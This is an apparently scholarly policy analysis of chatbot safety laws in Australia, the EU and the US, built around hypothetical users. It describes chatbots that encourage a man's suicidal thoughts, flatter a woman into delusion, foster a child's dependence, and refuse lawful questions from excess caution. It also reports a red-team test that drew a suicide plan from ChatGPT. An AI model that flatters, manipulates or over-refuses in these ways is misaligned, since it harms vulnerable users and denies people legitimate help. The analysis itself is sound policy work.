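The September draft did not mention emotional dependence. In the House, the government accepted an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, that added a type of chatbot behaviour to the harms the bill covered. The amendment applies when a chatbot's material or conduct both simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters "a child's dependence on it in place ...", according to the wording that Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes from the Guardian.

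The government acted after the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed alarm about people who call a chatbot their best friend. The amendment allows a chatbot to be affectionate if it does not also foster dependence, so some headlines overstated it by calling it a ban on emotional intimacy. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explains that children can still use chatbots.

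The amendment usefully covers conduct that "fosters" dependence, so the Commissioner should not need to know whether a company designed that conduct or its model learned it in training.

It is harder to prove that a chatbot has replaced human relationships, because a lonely child may have had few to begin with. Even the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues could not establish whether heavy use made people less sociable, and a regulator with one child's chat log will find it no easier. The amendment will therefore probably work best as a rule about what chatbots say.

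### Three users

Suppose three Australians run into trouble with chatbots. Martin, who is 45 and has lost his job, tells a general-purpose assistant that his family would be better off without him, and over several evenings it starts to agree. Claire, who is 38, asks the same assistant about her idea in physics. For six weeks it tells her that she has made a historic discovery, and she stops sleeping and spends her savings on patents. Ruby, who is 13, uses a companion chatbot that says it loves her and sounds hurt whenever she sees her friends.

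Martin has the clearest protection. The draft covered adults as well as children, and its list of serious harms included material that encourages people to consider suicide. Unlike the British offence of encouraging suicide, it did not depend on anyone's intention. One bad conversation would not prove a breach, because the provider only had to do what was reasonably practicable. But if the provider had never tested how its assistant responds when a user expresses despair over several evenings, the Commissioner would have a strong case.

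The same wording may also cover too much. Voluntary assisted dying is lawful in every Australian state, and a terminally ill woman might ask a chatbot how it works. A cautious provider could make its chatbot refuse, in case an answer seemed to encourage her to consider assisted dying. The November bill had a category of excluded material, which the Senate committee discussed in connection with public health, harm reduction, the public interest and religion. An exclusion like this could protect such answers, if companies trust it.

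Claire has much less protection. The list of serious harms does not include flattery, delusions, sleeplessness or lost savings, and the open category for unlisted harms protects only children. The duty would cover the assistant's replies if they encouraged her to attack a rival physicist, but by then she would already be very ill.

The draft offered one other way to help Claire. It required providers to assess all reasonably foreseeable risks, "including those relevant to" the duty, which implies that some of those risks were not on the lists. Providers then had to take effective measures, and failing to do so was itself a breach. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For a service with 2 million weekly Australian users, that would be 1,400 people a week, so a provider would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable. The Commissioner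 could therefore argue that the provider had to do something about Claire. The provider would reply that Parliament had listed the harms to adults that it cared about, and that an administrative requirement should not add others. A judge might accept that argument.

Chaney's amendment fits Ruby's case because her companion simulates intimacy and, by sounding hurt, encourages her to choose it over her friends. If the provider disputed this, the draft's open category and its rule about design features would give the Commissioner two more arguments. But the provider has to know that Ruby is a child, which may mean checking the ages of all its users. The committee's report discusses how such checks would affect privacy and access to lawful services.

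Small changes to the facts would weaken Ruby's case. If she were 18, the amendment would not apply, and her position would be closer to Claire's. If she used an assistant like Beth's, which never said it loved her and only told her it was fine to miss a party, the provider could deny simulating intimacy. The amendment describes a companion app, but Fraser and colleagues found that many of the most serious incidents involved general-purpose assistants.

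### Does a list make the duty too narrow or too broad?

Michael Davis, a critic of the law, argues that listing types of content narrows the duty. British campaigners made the same complaint about the Online Safety Act, and some Australians want a fully open-ended duty instead.

Claire's case supports Davis's criticism. By the time Parliament debated the bill, psychiatrists had already described the way in which she was harmed, yet she still has to rely on an argument about risk assessments. The criticism is weaker for children, because of the open category, and Chaney's amendment shows that Parliament can add a harm to the list within weeks. But Parliament did so after the prime minister had taken up the subject, and most harms will not get such prominent attention.

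The draft let the minister extend the lists to cover neglected harms. The minister first had to seek the Commissioner's advice and, in the case of adults, be satisfied that the material or conduct might cause serious harm. In principle, a minister could add prolonged encouragement of delusions without a new Act.

The opposition disliked that power. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* objected that the draft gave politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech", left too much to the communications minister and did too little to protect journalism. The Liberal-led Coalition also said it would vote against the later bill. The power that would help Claire could also let a future minister discourage opinions he disliked. Parliament can usually overturn rules made this way, and the draft required the minister to consider the Commissioner's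 advice, but not to follow it.

The Coalition's concern is strongest where a listed harm is close to an opinion. The draft treated material that encouraged "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as harmful to children. A 16-year-old preparing for a school debate might ask a chatbot for the best arguments against gender quotas. A cautious provider could train its chatbot to refuse every Australian teenager who asked, whereas a social network that deleted too many posts would still leave some of the arguments visible.

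Wells replied that the law was about protecting children from content that promotes hatred, violence and intimidation, not about "disagreeing with feminism or about expressing an opinion". The final bill amended the definition. Wells was describing the government's aim, but a provider's lawyers will pay more attention to the wording of the Act and the size of the fine.

Free speech is a weaker objection to Chaney's amendment. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics of the government's plans spoke of an "Orwellian" system of censorship. But the amendment restricts how a companion may treat a child, and it would be hard to name an opinion that the child could no longer hear because of it. A companion that may not make a 13-year-old feel guilty for seeing her friends can still discuss any subject with her and take any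 side.

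## The European Union: systemic risk, banned manipulation and unfair design

The European Union has no single duty like Australia's. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed AI companions for the European Parliament's research service in May and found no EU framework written for such products, only general laws that might apply. The Digital Services Act deals with very large services, and the AI Act deals with manipulation and disclosure. Other laws cover defective products, medical devices and personal data. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws and helps enforce them, proposed two more laws, one about children and one about unfair commercial practices.

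To see what this patchwork of rules offers a user, suppose Claire is in Lyon instead of Australia. The assistant still flatters her about her physics for six weeks, but nobody at the company designed it to manipulate her.

### What very large services must assess

The strictest part of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, the companies that run them must assess the "systemic risks" from the design, operation or use of their services. The risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights and elections, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. The companies must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. Independent auditors check their work, approved researchers can request data,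 and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

The assessment of a feed must cover its recommender system. The company behind Beth's video feed would have to assess whether ranking by watch time leads unhappy teenagers towards videos about hopelessness, even if every video is lawful. The company must also offer a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling her. The DSA is closer than Britain's Online Safety Act to the general duty that Woods and Perrin wanted, because the British act starts from listed kinds of content.

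Results have been slow. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a discussion paper from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, points out that addictive features remain on services that the DSA plainly covers. The regulator must show that a design choice creates a systemic risk and that the company's response is inadequate, and companies can contest both for years.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

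On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the DSA's top tier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so the DSA's risk duties have not yet been tested on a chatbot.

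The designation may not cover the conversations that harmed Claire. Lawmakers wrote the DSA for companies that pass on other people's material, so it is an awkward fit for a chatbot that generates its own replies. In April, before the decision, Goutbeek predicted that designation would cover ChatGPT's search function but not ordinary conversation, "where companion-like behaviour occurs". The decision looks broader, since Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT itself. The Commission describes it as a hybrid that can answer questions and search the internet to generate answers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*.

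If the designated service is the whole of ChatGPT, OpenAI must assess whether sycophancy damages its users' mental health. If the service is only the search function, most of Claire's six weeks fall outside the duty, because an assistant can flatter a user without searching the web. OpenAI has a reason to prefer the narrower reading, and the EU's courts may have to decide which one is correct.

On the first reading, OpenAI could hardly argue that the risk is too small to be systemic. At its published rates, about 70,000 of 100 million European users in a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

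But classifying a chatbot as a search engine leaves it outside the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces and its specific duty to protect children, which apply only to online platforms. The systemic risk duties also apply only above a threshold number of users. A companion app with 2 million European users who talk to it all evening is therefore exempt from them, although it may do more harm per user than ChatGPT.

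### Would the ban on manipulation help Claire?

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It applies to companies of any size. Most chatbots belong to the Act's "limited risk" category, which requires little beyond transparency. But according to Tech Policy Press, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, stresses that the ban covers all AI systems.

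To prove manipulation, a regulator must show that the system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The regulator must also show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

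Technique is the hardest of these to prove in Claire's case. Nothing was subliminal, because she read every word. Goutbeek argues that proving purposeful manipulation means proving intent, which is difficult when the behaviour emerged in training. The Act helps the regulator somewhat, because it covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and under its preamble the provider need not have intended significant harm. In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the Commission also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, including from human ratings, without its provider intending this. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the word "purposefully" is still in the Act. A judge could reasonably find that a company which trained its assistant on users' approval was careless about flattery but did not act purposefully.

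Claire's case is stronger on the second element. She decided to buy the patents because the assistant had told her something false. The regulator would still have to show that she would have kept her money otherwise, which raises the same difficulty as proving causation in the American lawsuits. If she was becoming manic anyway, she might have spent it on something else.

Harm should be the easiest requirement for her to meet. Losing one's savings and becoming seriously ill are both significant harms, and the Act recognises harm that accumulates over time. Most people whom a chatbot influences would not meet this requirement. Goutbeek notes that being persuaded to vote for another party is not in itself a harm to the voter. Emotional dependence is harder to classify. Goutbeek cites a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which relationship-oriented AI increased attachment. Participants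 assigned to more frequent use felt no better and wanted to use AI more, but a lack of benefit is not a significant harm.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The regulator does not have to prove a purposeful technique, but must still prove distorted behaviour and significant harm. Ruby is protected because of her age, 13. Martin, who lost his job, might be protected because of his economic situation. Claire had a job, savings and no diagnosis when she first asked about physics, so she is not protected unless a court treats the illness that developed during the conversations as a disability.

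In *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), Krook doubts that the Act will prevent this type of harm. A chatbot can worsen someone's state of mind over months through conversations that each seem insignificant, and Krook thinks people who are already ill are especially at risk. *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act* tests the Character.AI case against the Act and similarly finds that its risk categories do not adequately address influence over long conversations. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

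These criticisms are largely right about assistants like Claire's. A company that never tested its assistant for sycophancy may breach a duty of care for that reason alone, whereas under Article 5's ban a regulator must prove that the system manipulated or exploited someone. The ban would work better against a company whose internal messages showed that it knew flattery kept unwell users talking and chose to increase it.

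### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to build chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) describes amendments proposed in November 2025 to phase the Act in more gradually. They would have postponed rules for high-risk systems and given existing products longer to label AI-generated content, but they did not change the starting dates of the disclosure duty or the ban on manipulation.

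Disclosure protects people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. It would not have helped Claire, who knew from the beginning that she was using an assistant. She may even have trusted its opinion of her physics more because it was a machine that seemed to draw on the whole literature.

Krook makes a broader case against relying on labels. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a simple program that turned people's statements into questions, and was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved with it. Krook also says there is growing evidence that labels can deepen users' trust in a system. If that is right, a company could make its chatbot more influential by complying fully with Article 50.

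### The code for the most capable models

The AI Act also regulates the models that chatbots run on. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to assess and reduce those risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this duty. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. According to Goutbeek, it lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks and mentions influence that is exerted over several turns of conversation and that people cannot reasonably detect.

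This seems to describe Claire's six weeks. But Goutbeek reads the code as mainly about people who use AI to persuade or deceive others, such as in a disinformation campaign, and wants the Commission to clarify that the code also covers a system's influence on its own users.

The duties also depend on computing power. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is:

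training calculations ≈ 6 × number of internal values × number of pieces of text

Krook describes a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself and join it in heaven. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open-source model with about 6 billion parameters, trained on about 400 billion tokens. Those figures imply about 1.4 × 10²² training operations, roughly one seven-hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

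A threshold of this kind makes sense for dangers that grow with a model's general ability, such as help with cyberattacks. It is a poor guide to attachment, because people grew attached to much weaker programs. It is also not a very good guide to persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed in trials that included a model small enough to run on a laptop.

### Defective products, medical devices and personal data

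Claire might do better to sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, so she would not have to argue that point as Megan Garcia did in Florida. Nor would she have to prove that the company was careless. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, a court can presume one that she has shown to be likely. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage, so her illness could support a claim, though the loss of her savings could not do so by itself.

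The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so the provider could still argue that Claire is complaining about what the assistant told her. She would have to blame the training that made it flatter her instead.

Under medical device law, a chatbot's status depends on what its manufacturer intended it to do. A chatbot sold to treat depression may need approval before anyone can use it, while a general-purpose assistant that millions of people consult about depression does not. Krook illustrates the risk with a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to someone with an eating disorder. Goutbeek adds that a clinician who wants to study how ordinary chatbots affect psychiatric patients would have to register them as medical devices and get them approved, even though the same patients can use them freely at home. This makes it harder to gather the evidence a regulator would need.

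Data protection law requires a legal basis for storing what users confide, with stricter conditions for health information. Claire could use this law to get a copy of what the provider holds about her, which would help her in court. But a company can handle her messages lawfully and still send her terrible replies.

In a 2026 article, Hong Wu of the University of Oxford argues that these laws are built around individual rights and finished products, neither of which suits a relationship (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI*, 2026). Wu identifies three mismatches. Reasoning about rights does not capture relational harm. The law focuses on people who are vulnerable from the start, but a user may become vulnerable during the relationship. Product rules are poorly suited to supervising care that continues over time. Claire's trouble with Article 5 is a clear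 example of the second mismatch.

Wu proposes a "relational duty of care", which would arise when a user is in serious need. It differs from a doctor's duty to a patient, and a company could owe it without offering any treatment. The company that runs the application would bear most of the duty, and others would bear smaller shares. This allocation is sensible because the application's operator writes the system prompt and stores the chatbot's memory, while the model's developer may never see the conversations.

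Courts and regulators would apply Wu's duty without a new statute, by using it to interpret broad terms in existing law, such as the level of safety that people may expect from a product. That makes it quicker to adopt but less certain, since a company could not know in advance how serious a need must be to trigger the duty. For Claire, the duty might have begun when she mentioned that she had stopped sleeping.

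### Memory and attachment in the KIDS Act

The European Commission's first autumn proposal, the *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026, deals directly with emotional dependence, but only for children. It would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. Galissaire (2026) points out in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that chatbots would instead face design rules, without a clear minimum age.

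Galissaire reports a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among those aged 11 and 12, 40% said they used general-purpose AI tools at least weekly, but the figure based on their parents' answers was 26%. Of the users in that age group, 14% said they confided in the tools. A law that relied on parents to notice a problem would miss many of these children.

Article 14 of the proposal covers both companions and general-purpose chatbots that children can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though small companies would be exempt from monitoring. This exemption is hard to justify, since dependence takes months to appear and some companion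 apps are made by small companies.

Providers could not, by default, reuse information from a child's earlier conversations unless safety required it. In Beth's case, this rule would have prevented the saved note about Jess from influencing the chatbot's reply about the birthday party. Roeingh warns that memory can also protect a child, since a chatbot with no record of last night's suicidal thoughts may miss their importance today. The safety exception partly addresses this, but the provider would have to store everything to have the dangerous parts available.

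Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly mention training. A model may have learned its warm and agreeable manner from raters' feedback. In that case, no single feature creates users' dependence, and switching off the memory would not change the model's manner. But the article covers "system behaviors" as well as features, so a regulator could test how a chatbot behaves without tracing the behaviour to its source. This is an advantage over the AI Act's ban.

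### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which is still a proposal and would protect adults too. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position when the post was published, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the Act came into force. Until then, the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which the Act would replace, still applies.

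Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles the DSA's ban, but Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, whether or not its chatbot counts as a platform or a search engine. It also requires less proof than the AI Act, because it mentions neither a purposeful technique nor significant harm. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

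The lower standard matters for companion apps that respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they will miss. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". A message that keeps someone from leaving may therefore well be a breach. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*.

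The new definition of vulnerability would help Claire somewhat. It covers a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, and several weeks without sleep might qualify. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. The law would govern only commercial practices, so Claire would still have to connect her case to commerce. A paid subscription that she kept renewing would help. The provider would argue that an interface means buttons and menus, not the chatbot's opinion of her physics.

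The measures on addictive design are less promising for chatbots. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to let people turn off features such as endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The objection is especially strong for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the flattering chatbot and trusted it more, so those who most need to turn the flattery off are unlikely to try.

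### Goutbeek's case for a duty of care

In a paper in April, Goutbeek asked the Commission to put a duty of care into the Digital Fairness Act. The argument starts with OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it would show advertisements to users of free ChatGPT. A subscriber who gets what she wants in two messages costs little to serve, whereas long and revealing conversations bring in more advertising income. Goutbeek expects this to push companies towards flattery and attachment. OpenAI has promised to label advertisements and keep them separate from replies, and Goutbeek wants the law to hold companies to that promise before they depend on the income.

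The proposed duty would apply when people use a system in emotionally sensitive ways, such as confiding fears or asking for help with their mental health. It would depend on how people actually use the product, regardless of how the company markets it. This would cover general-purpose assistants, and it suits the way people start by asking for help with essays and emails and later confide in the chatbot. A provider that did not want the duty would have to actively discourage people from using its chatbot for health.

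Those that accepted it would have to involve clinicians in design, monitor what happens to users and refer them to professional care when appropriate. They could not use guilt to keep people talking or present a chatbot as being in love. They would also have to let users take their data elsewhere, and to plan for shutting a companion down, because some users grieve when that happens.

The option to discourage such use is a weak point. A company could have its assistant give a disclaimer at the first sign of sadness and then continue as before, or refuse to talk at all. Either might free the company from the duty while leaving Martin worse off.

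Goutbeek is more persuasive on why the existing laws will be hard to enforce. Much of the harm happens in private, outside the product's intended use, and only to some users. A chatbot may flatter a lonely person and be candid with someone checking a fact, or behave well in English and badly in a language with less training data. Regulators have no clear way to observe a personal conversation that lasts for months, and the company that can observe it has few obligations to share what it knows.

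Outsiders can test chatbots even though users' conversations are private. Goutbeek cites researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as 13-year-olds and, after 65 minutes, got ChatGPT to write a detailed suicide plan. ChatGPT's designation, which came four months after the paper, will also let the Commission and approved researchers ask OpenAI for data. Such tests and data requests do little for a small companion app whose users talk to it for a year. For those apps, Goutbeek proposes that an independent body publish safety ratings, as Euro NCAP does for cars.

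The summary in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists manipulative interfaces, influencers, personalisation, addictive design, prices and contracts. It does not include the central request, a duty of care for emotional conversations, but the Parliament and the Council could still add one.

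## Rules written for companion chatbots in the United States and China

A legislature can regulate chatbots by defining one kind of product and listing what its provider must do, without asking how much care is reasonable. New York took this approach in 2025 with a short law on AI companions, and California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts 16 more chatbot laws signed in the first seven months of 2026. Several states modelled their proposals on SB 243.

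### What the two laws require

Fraser and colleagues divide such rules into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep out some users, usually children, or stop a chatbot from producing certain content. Relational rules cover how the chatbot treats the user over time. Accountability rules make the provider answer for its conduct, through reports, complaints or lawsuits.

| Subject | New York (2025) | California's SB 243 | Kind of rule |
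|---|---|---|---|
| Product covered | AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | AI capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | Scope |
| Reminders | Everyone: not a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Anyone who could reasonably be misled: not a human. Known minors: also a reminder every three hours to take a break | Relational |
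| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect and address what users express, with referral to crisis services | A published protocol to prevent such content, with referral to crisis services | Block |
| Minors | No separate rules | Measures against sexual images and against urging a known minor to have sex | Block |
| Reports | None | Yearly, from July 2027 | Accountability |
| Who may sue | The attorney general | Anyone whom a violation injures | Accountability |
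| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs | Accountability |

Both laws define the chatbots they cover by their relationship with the user, but the reminder is the only rule in either law that addresses that relationship. Neither law bars children from using these chatbots. California's rules for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to find out.

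### Is ChatGPT a companion?

The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines a companion as a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. Because "and" joins these criteria, a chatbot that never asks an unprompted emotional question seems to fall outside the law, however much its users confide in it.

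The law also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this exempts ChatGPT, since many people use it for essays and code. The attorney general could reply by citing a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT may "act like a friend" if a user wants it to. Fraser and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT, but favour including it. The exclusion depends on how the company designs and advertises its system, both of which it controls, and hardly at all on how people use it. Ayrin's relationship with the ChatGPT boyfriend she named Leo would therefore not determine whether the law applies.

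California's exclusion is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) excludes a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. People use ChatGPT for other things, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that the law appears to cover it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a little more cautiously expect the same definition to capture "some general purpose chatbots". Because the exclusion depends on how a bot is used, a bot can lose it when customers start confiding in the bot, even if the company has changed nothing. But the law covers only bots capable of meeting social needs, so it should not apply to a program that only answers questions about parcels.

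Whether general-purpose assistants count as companion chatbots matters because Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas both used such assistants. JCOTS argues that lawmakers should stop trying to separate companions from other chatbots, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design. It wants the law to cover all chatbots except those that a risk assessment shows to be safe or that have built-in limits, such as no memory between conversations. A shop's customer service bot could be exempt, but a company could not avoid the law by changing how it advertises its chatbot.

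### What a reminder can do

Suppose Beth lives in New York, the law covers her assistant, and she talks to it from 9 p.m. to 1 a.m. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), she would see a notice at 9 p.m. and again at midnight that she is not communicating with a human, which she already knew.

Fraser and colleagues explain why such notices may do little. People can respond emotionally to a chatbot while knowing that it is artificial, and some deliberately set that knowledge aside to enjoy the conversation more. The researchers still support notices because they cost little and may help some users. Their argument relies on research into how people respond to chatbots in general, not on a trial comparing people who saw reminders with people who did not.

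The wording also doesn't address the belief that a chatbot is conscious. Chatbots sometimes present themselves as sentient, as they did in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Someone who believes that a conscious machine loves him can accept the statement "you are not communicating with a human" and still hold that belief.

A reminder every three hours reaches few people, since participants in the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues used the chatbot for only minutes a day on average. Someone who writes to a companion 30 times a day, for a few minutes each time, might never see one, because both laws require the reminder only for "continuing" interactions and neither defines when an interaction ends.

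California's reminder to take a break has a better rationale than the notice that the chatbot isn't human, because it interrupts the conversation and gives a child a natural point to stop. JCOTS would extend break reminders to all users and show them every two hours. A provider could easily test the reminders by randomly assigning users to different intervals and measuring how long they keep chatting. Until somebody does, reminders are an easy precaution with an unknown benefit, and a company that relied on them alone would have a weak claim to have taken care.

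### Crisis protocols and their enforcement

New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025), is triggered by what the user writes. California's rule also covers the chatbot's output, because it requires a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. This difference would matter if a chatbot raised the subject itself. Neither rule deals well with an exchange like Sewell Setzer's last one, which did not mention suicide.

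The New York and California laws both require a referral to crisis services, but neither expressly requires the chatbot to stop what it was doing. A New York court could find that a provider had not made reasonable efforts to "address" the danger if its chatbot gave a telephone number and then resumed a role-play. California's wording offers weaker support for such a claim, unless the role-play itself contained suicide content.

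From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The number will be hard to interpret. For every million users, the hypothetical detector that flagged 11,335 a week would generate about 590,000 referrals a year, about 520,000 of them to people with no signs of suicidal planning. An operator with a worse detector that missed most people in danger could report a much smaller and more reassuring figure. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the law does not require them to report missed cases or false alarms.

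Victims can sue under California's law but not under New York's, although Fraser and colleagues write that they can sue under both. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* (2025) reproduces the clause that lets only the attorney general enforce the New York law, and Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms that there is no private cause of action. Penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, not to injured New Yorkers, who would have to sue for negligence or a defective product.

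A Californian injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation without proving the dollar value of the injury. If each missed reminder counts as a separate violation, a child who should have seen 40 could claim $40,000. But the child would have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury, which would be difficult to prove.

### Adam's Law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), it is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's rules for known minors, and most of its new obligations begin on 1 July 2027.

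Operators can no longer avoid giving children protections by not knowing users' ages. According to Eichen and Leong, they must determine every user's age or give everybody the children's protections. An app will usually get an age bracket from the phone's operating system. A website's operator must make a reasonable determination of age, and the state's proposed regulations would not let it simply ask users how old they are.

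An operator that allows child users must assess a new or substantially changed chatbot before release for risks of physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must then submit to independent audits. Push notifications and memory between conversations must be off by default. Lecher reports that minors will have time limits and that operators must alert parents to a threat of self-harm. But Eichen and Leong describe a choice between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, which is safer for a child who is afraid of a parent.

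An operator that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all of this. Some companies will probably do that, and it is unclear whether teenagers would then stop using companions or switch to ones from less careful companies.

An earlier version of California's bill would have given operators a general duty to ensure that a companion posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor. The CalMatters (2026) summary of the final version does not include this duty, but it does include the assessments, the audits and a right for harmed children to sue. These requirements are mostly procedural, so an operator might comply with them and still offer a chatbot that a careful company would have withdrawn.

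The year before, Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Unlike a duty of care, this test made no allowance for reasonable precautions that sometimes fail. Since a language model's replies are partly random, few providers could have been confident of passing it.

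### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026 and in force from 1 January 2027, goes further in regulating the relationship between chatbot and user. The bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to anyone under 18. A chatbot may not claim to have human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, or encourage secrecy or isolation.

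The law also drops the definition that left it unclear in 2025 whether ChatGPT was covered. It instead covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language. A research tool or customer service bot available to the public is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. Anyone can test this by asking it about something else.

On paper, the law protects users the operator actually knows are minors. But operators must use an approved method to establish that adults are not known minors before giving them the listed features, so an adult who refuses to prove her age may get the children's version. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at least one method must not rely on government identification.

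Beth would gain a great deal from these rules. The ban on flattery covers the agreeable reply about her boyfriend, and the ban on encouraging isolation arguably covers the advice to skip the party. The chatbot also could not have used the note about Jess, because it is barred from drawing on personal matters from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before.

That last rule could cause a chatbot to miss warning signs. Roeingh saw the same danger in the EU's proposed limits on memory, but the EU proposal makes an exception for safety. The bill makes none, even for what a child has said about her mental health. New York's 2025 law still requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, so the two laws conflict, and the attorney general should use the rulemaking power to settle which prevails.

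Other bans could stop harmless or helpful replies. A chatbot must not ask unsolicited questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response, so asking Beth how she was coping might be unlawful. It also must not suggest that it is a human character, which, read literally, forbids it from playing Napoleon for a history class. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

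### Duties of care in other states and in Congress

By November 2026, legislators had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). JCOTS reports that most state proposals include reminders, crisis protocols, reporting and stricter rules for minors, with enforcement by the attorney general. It does not list a general duty of care among these common provisions, although individual states may have gone further.

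On 30 November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) pointed out that no US federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The advocacy group wants companies to have a legal duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, and to back this up by running safety evaluations and publishing the results. It argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and that teenagers can move to chatbots with weaker safeguards.

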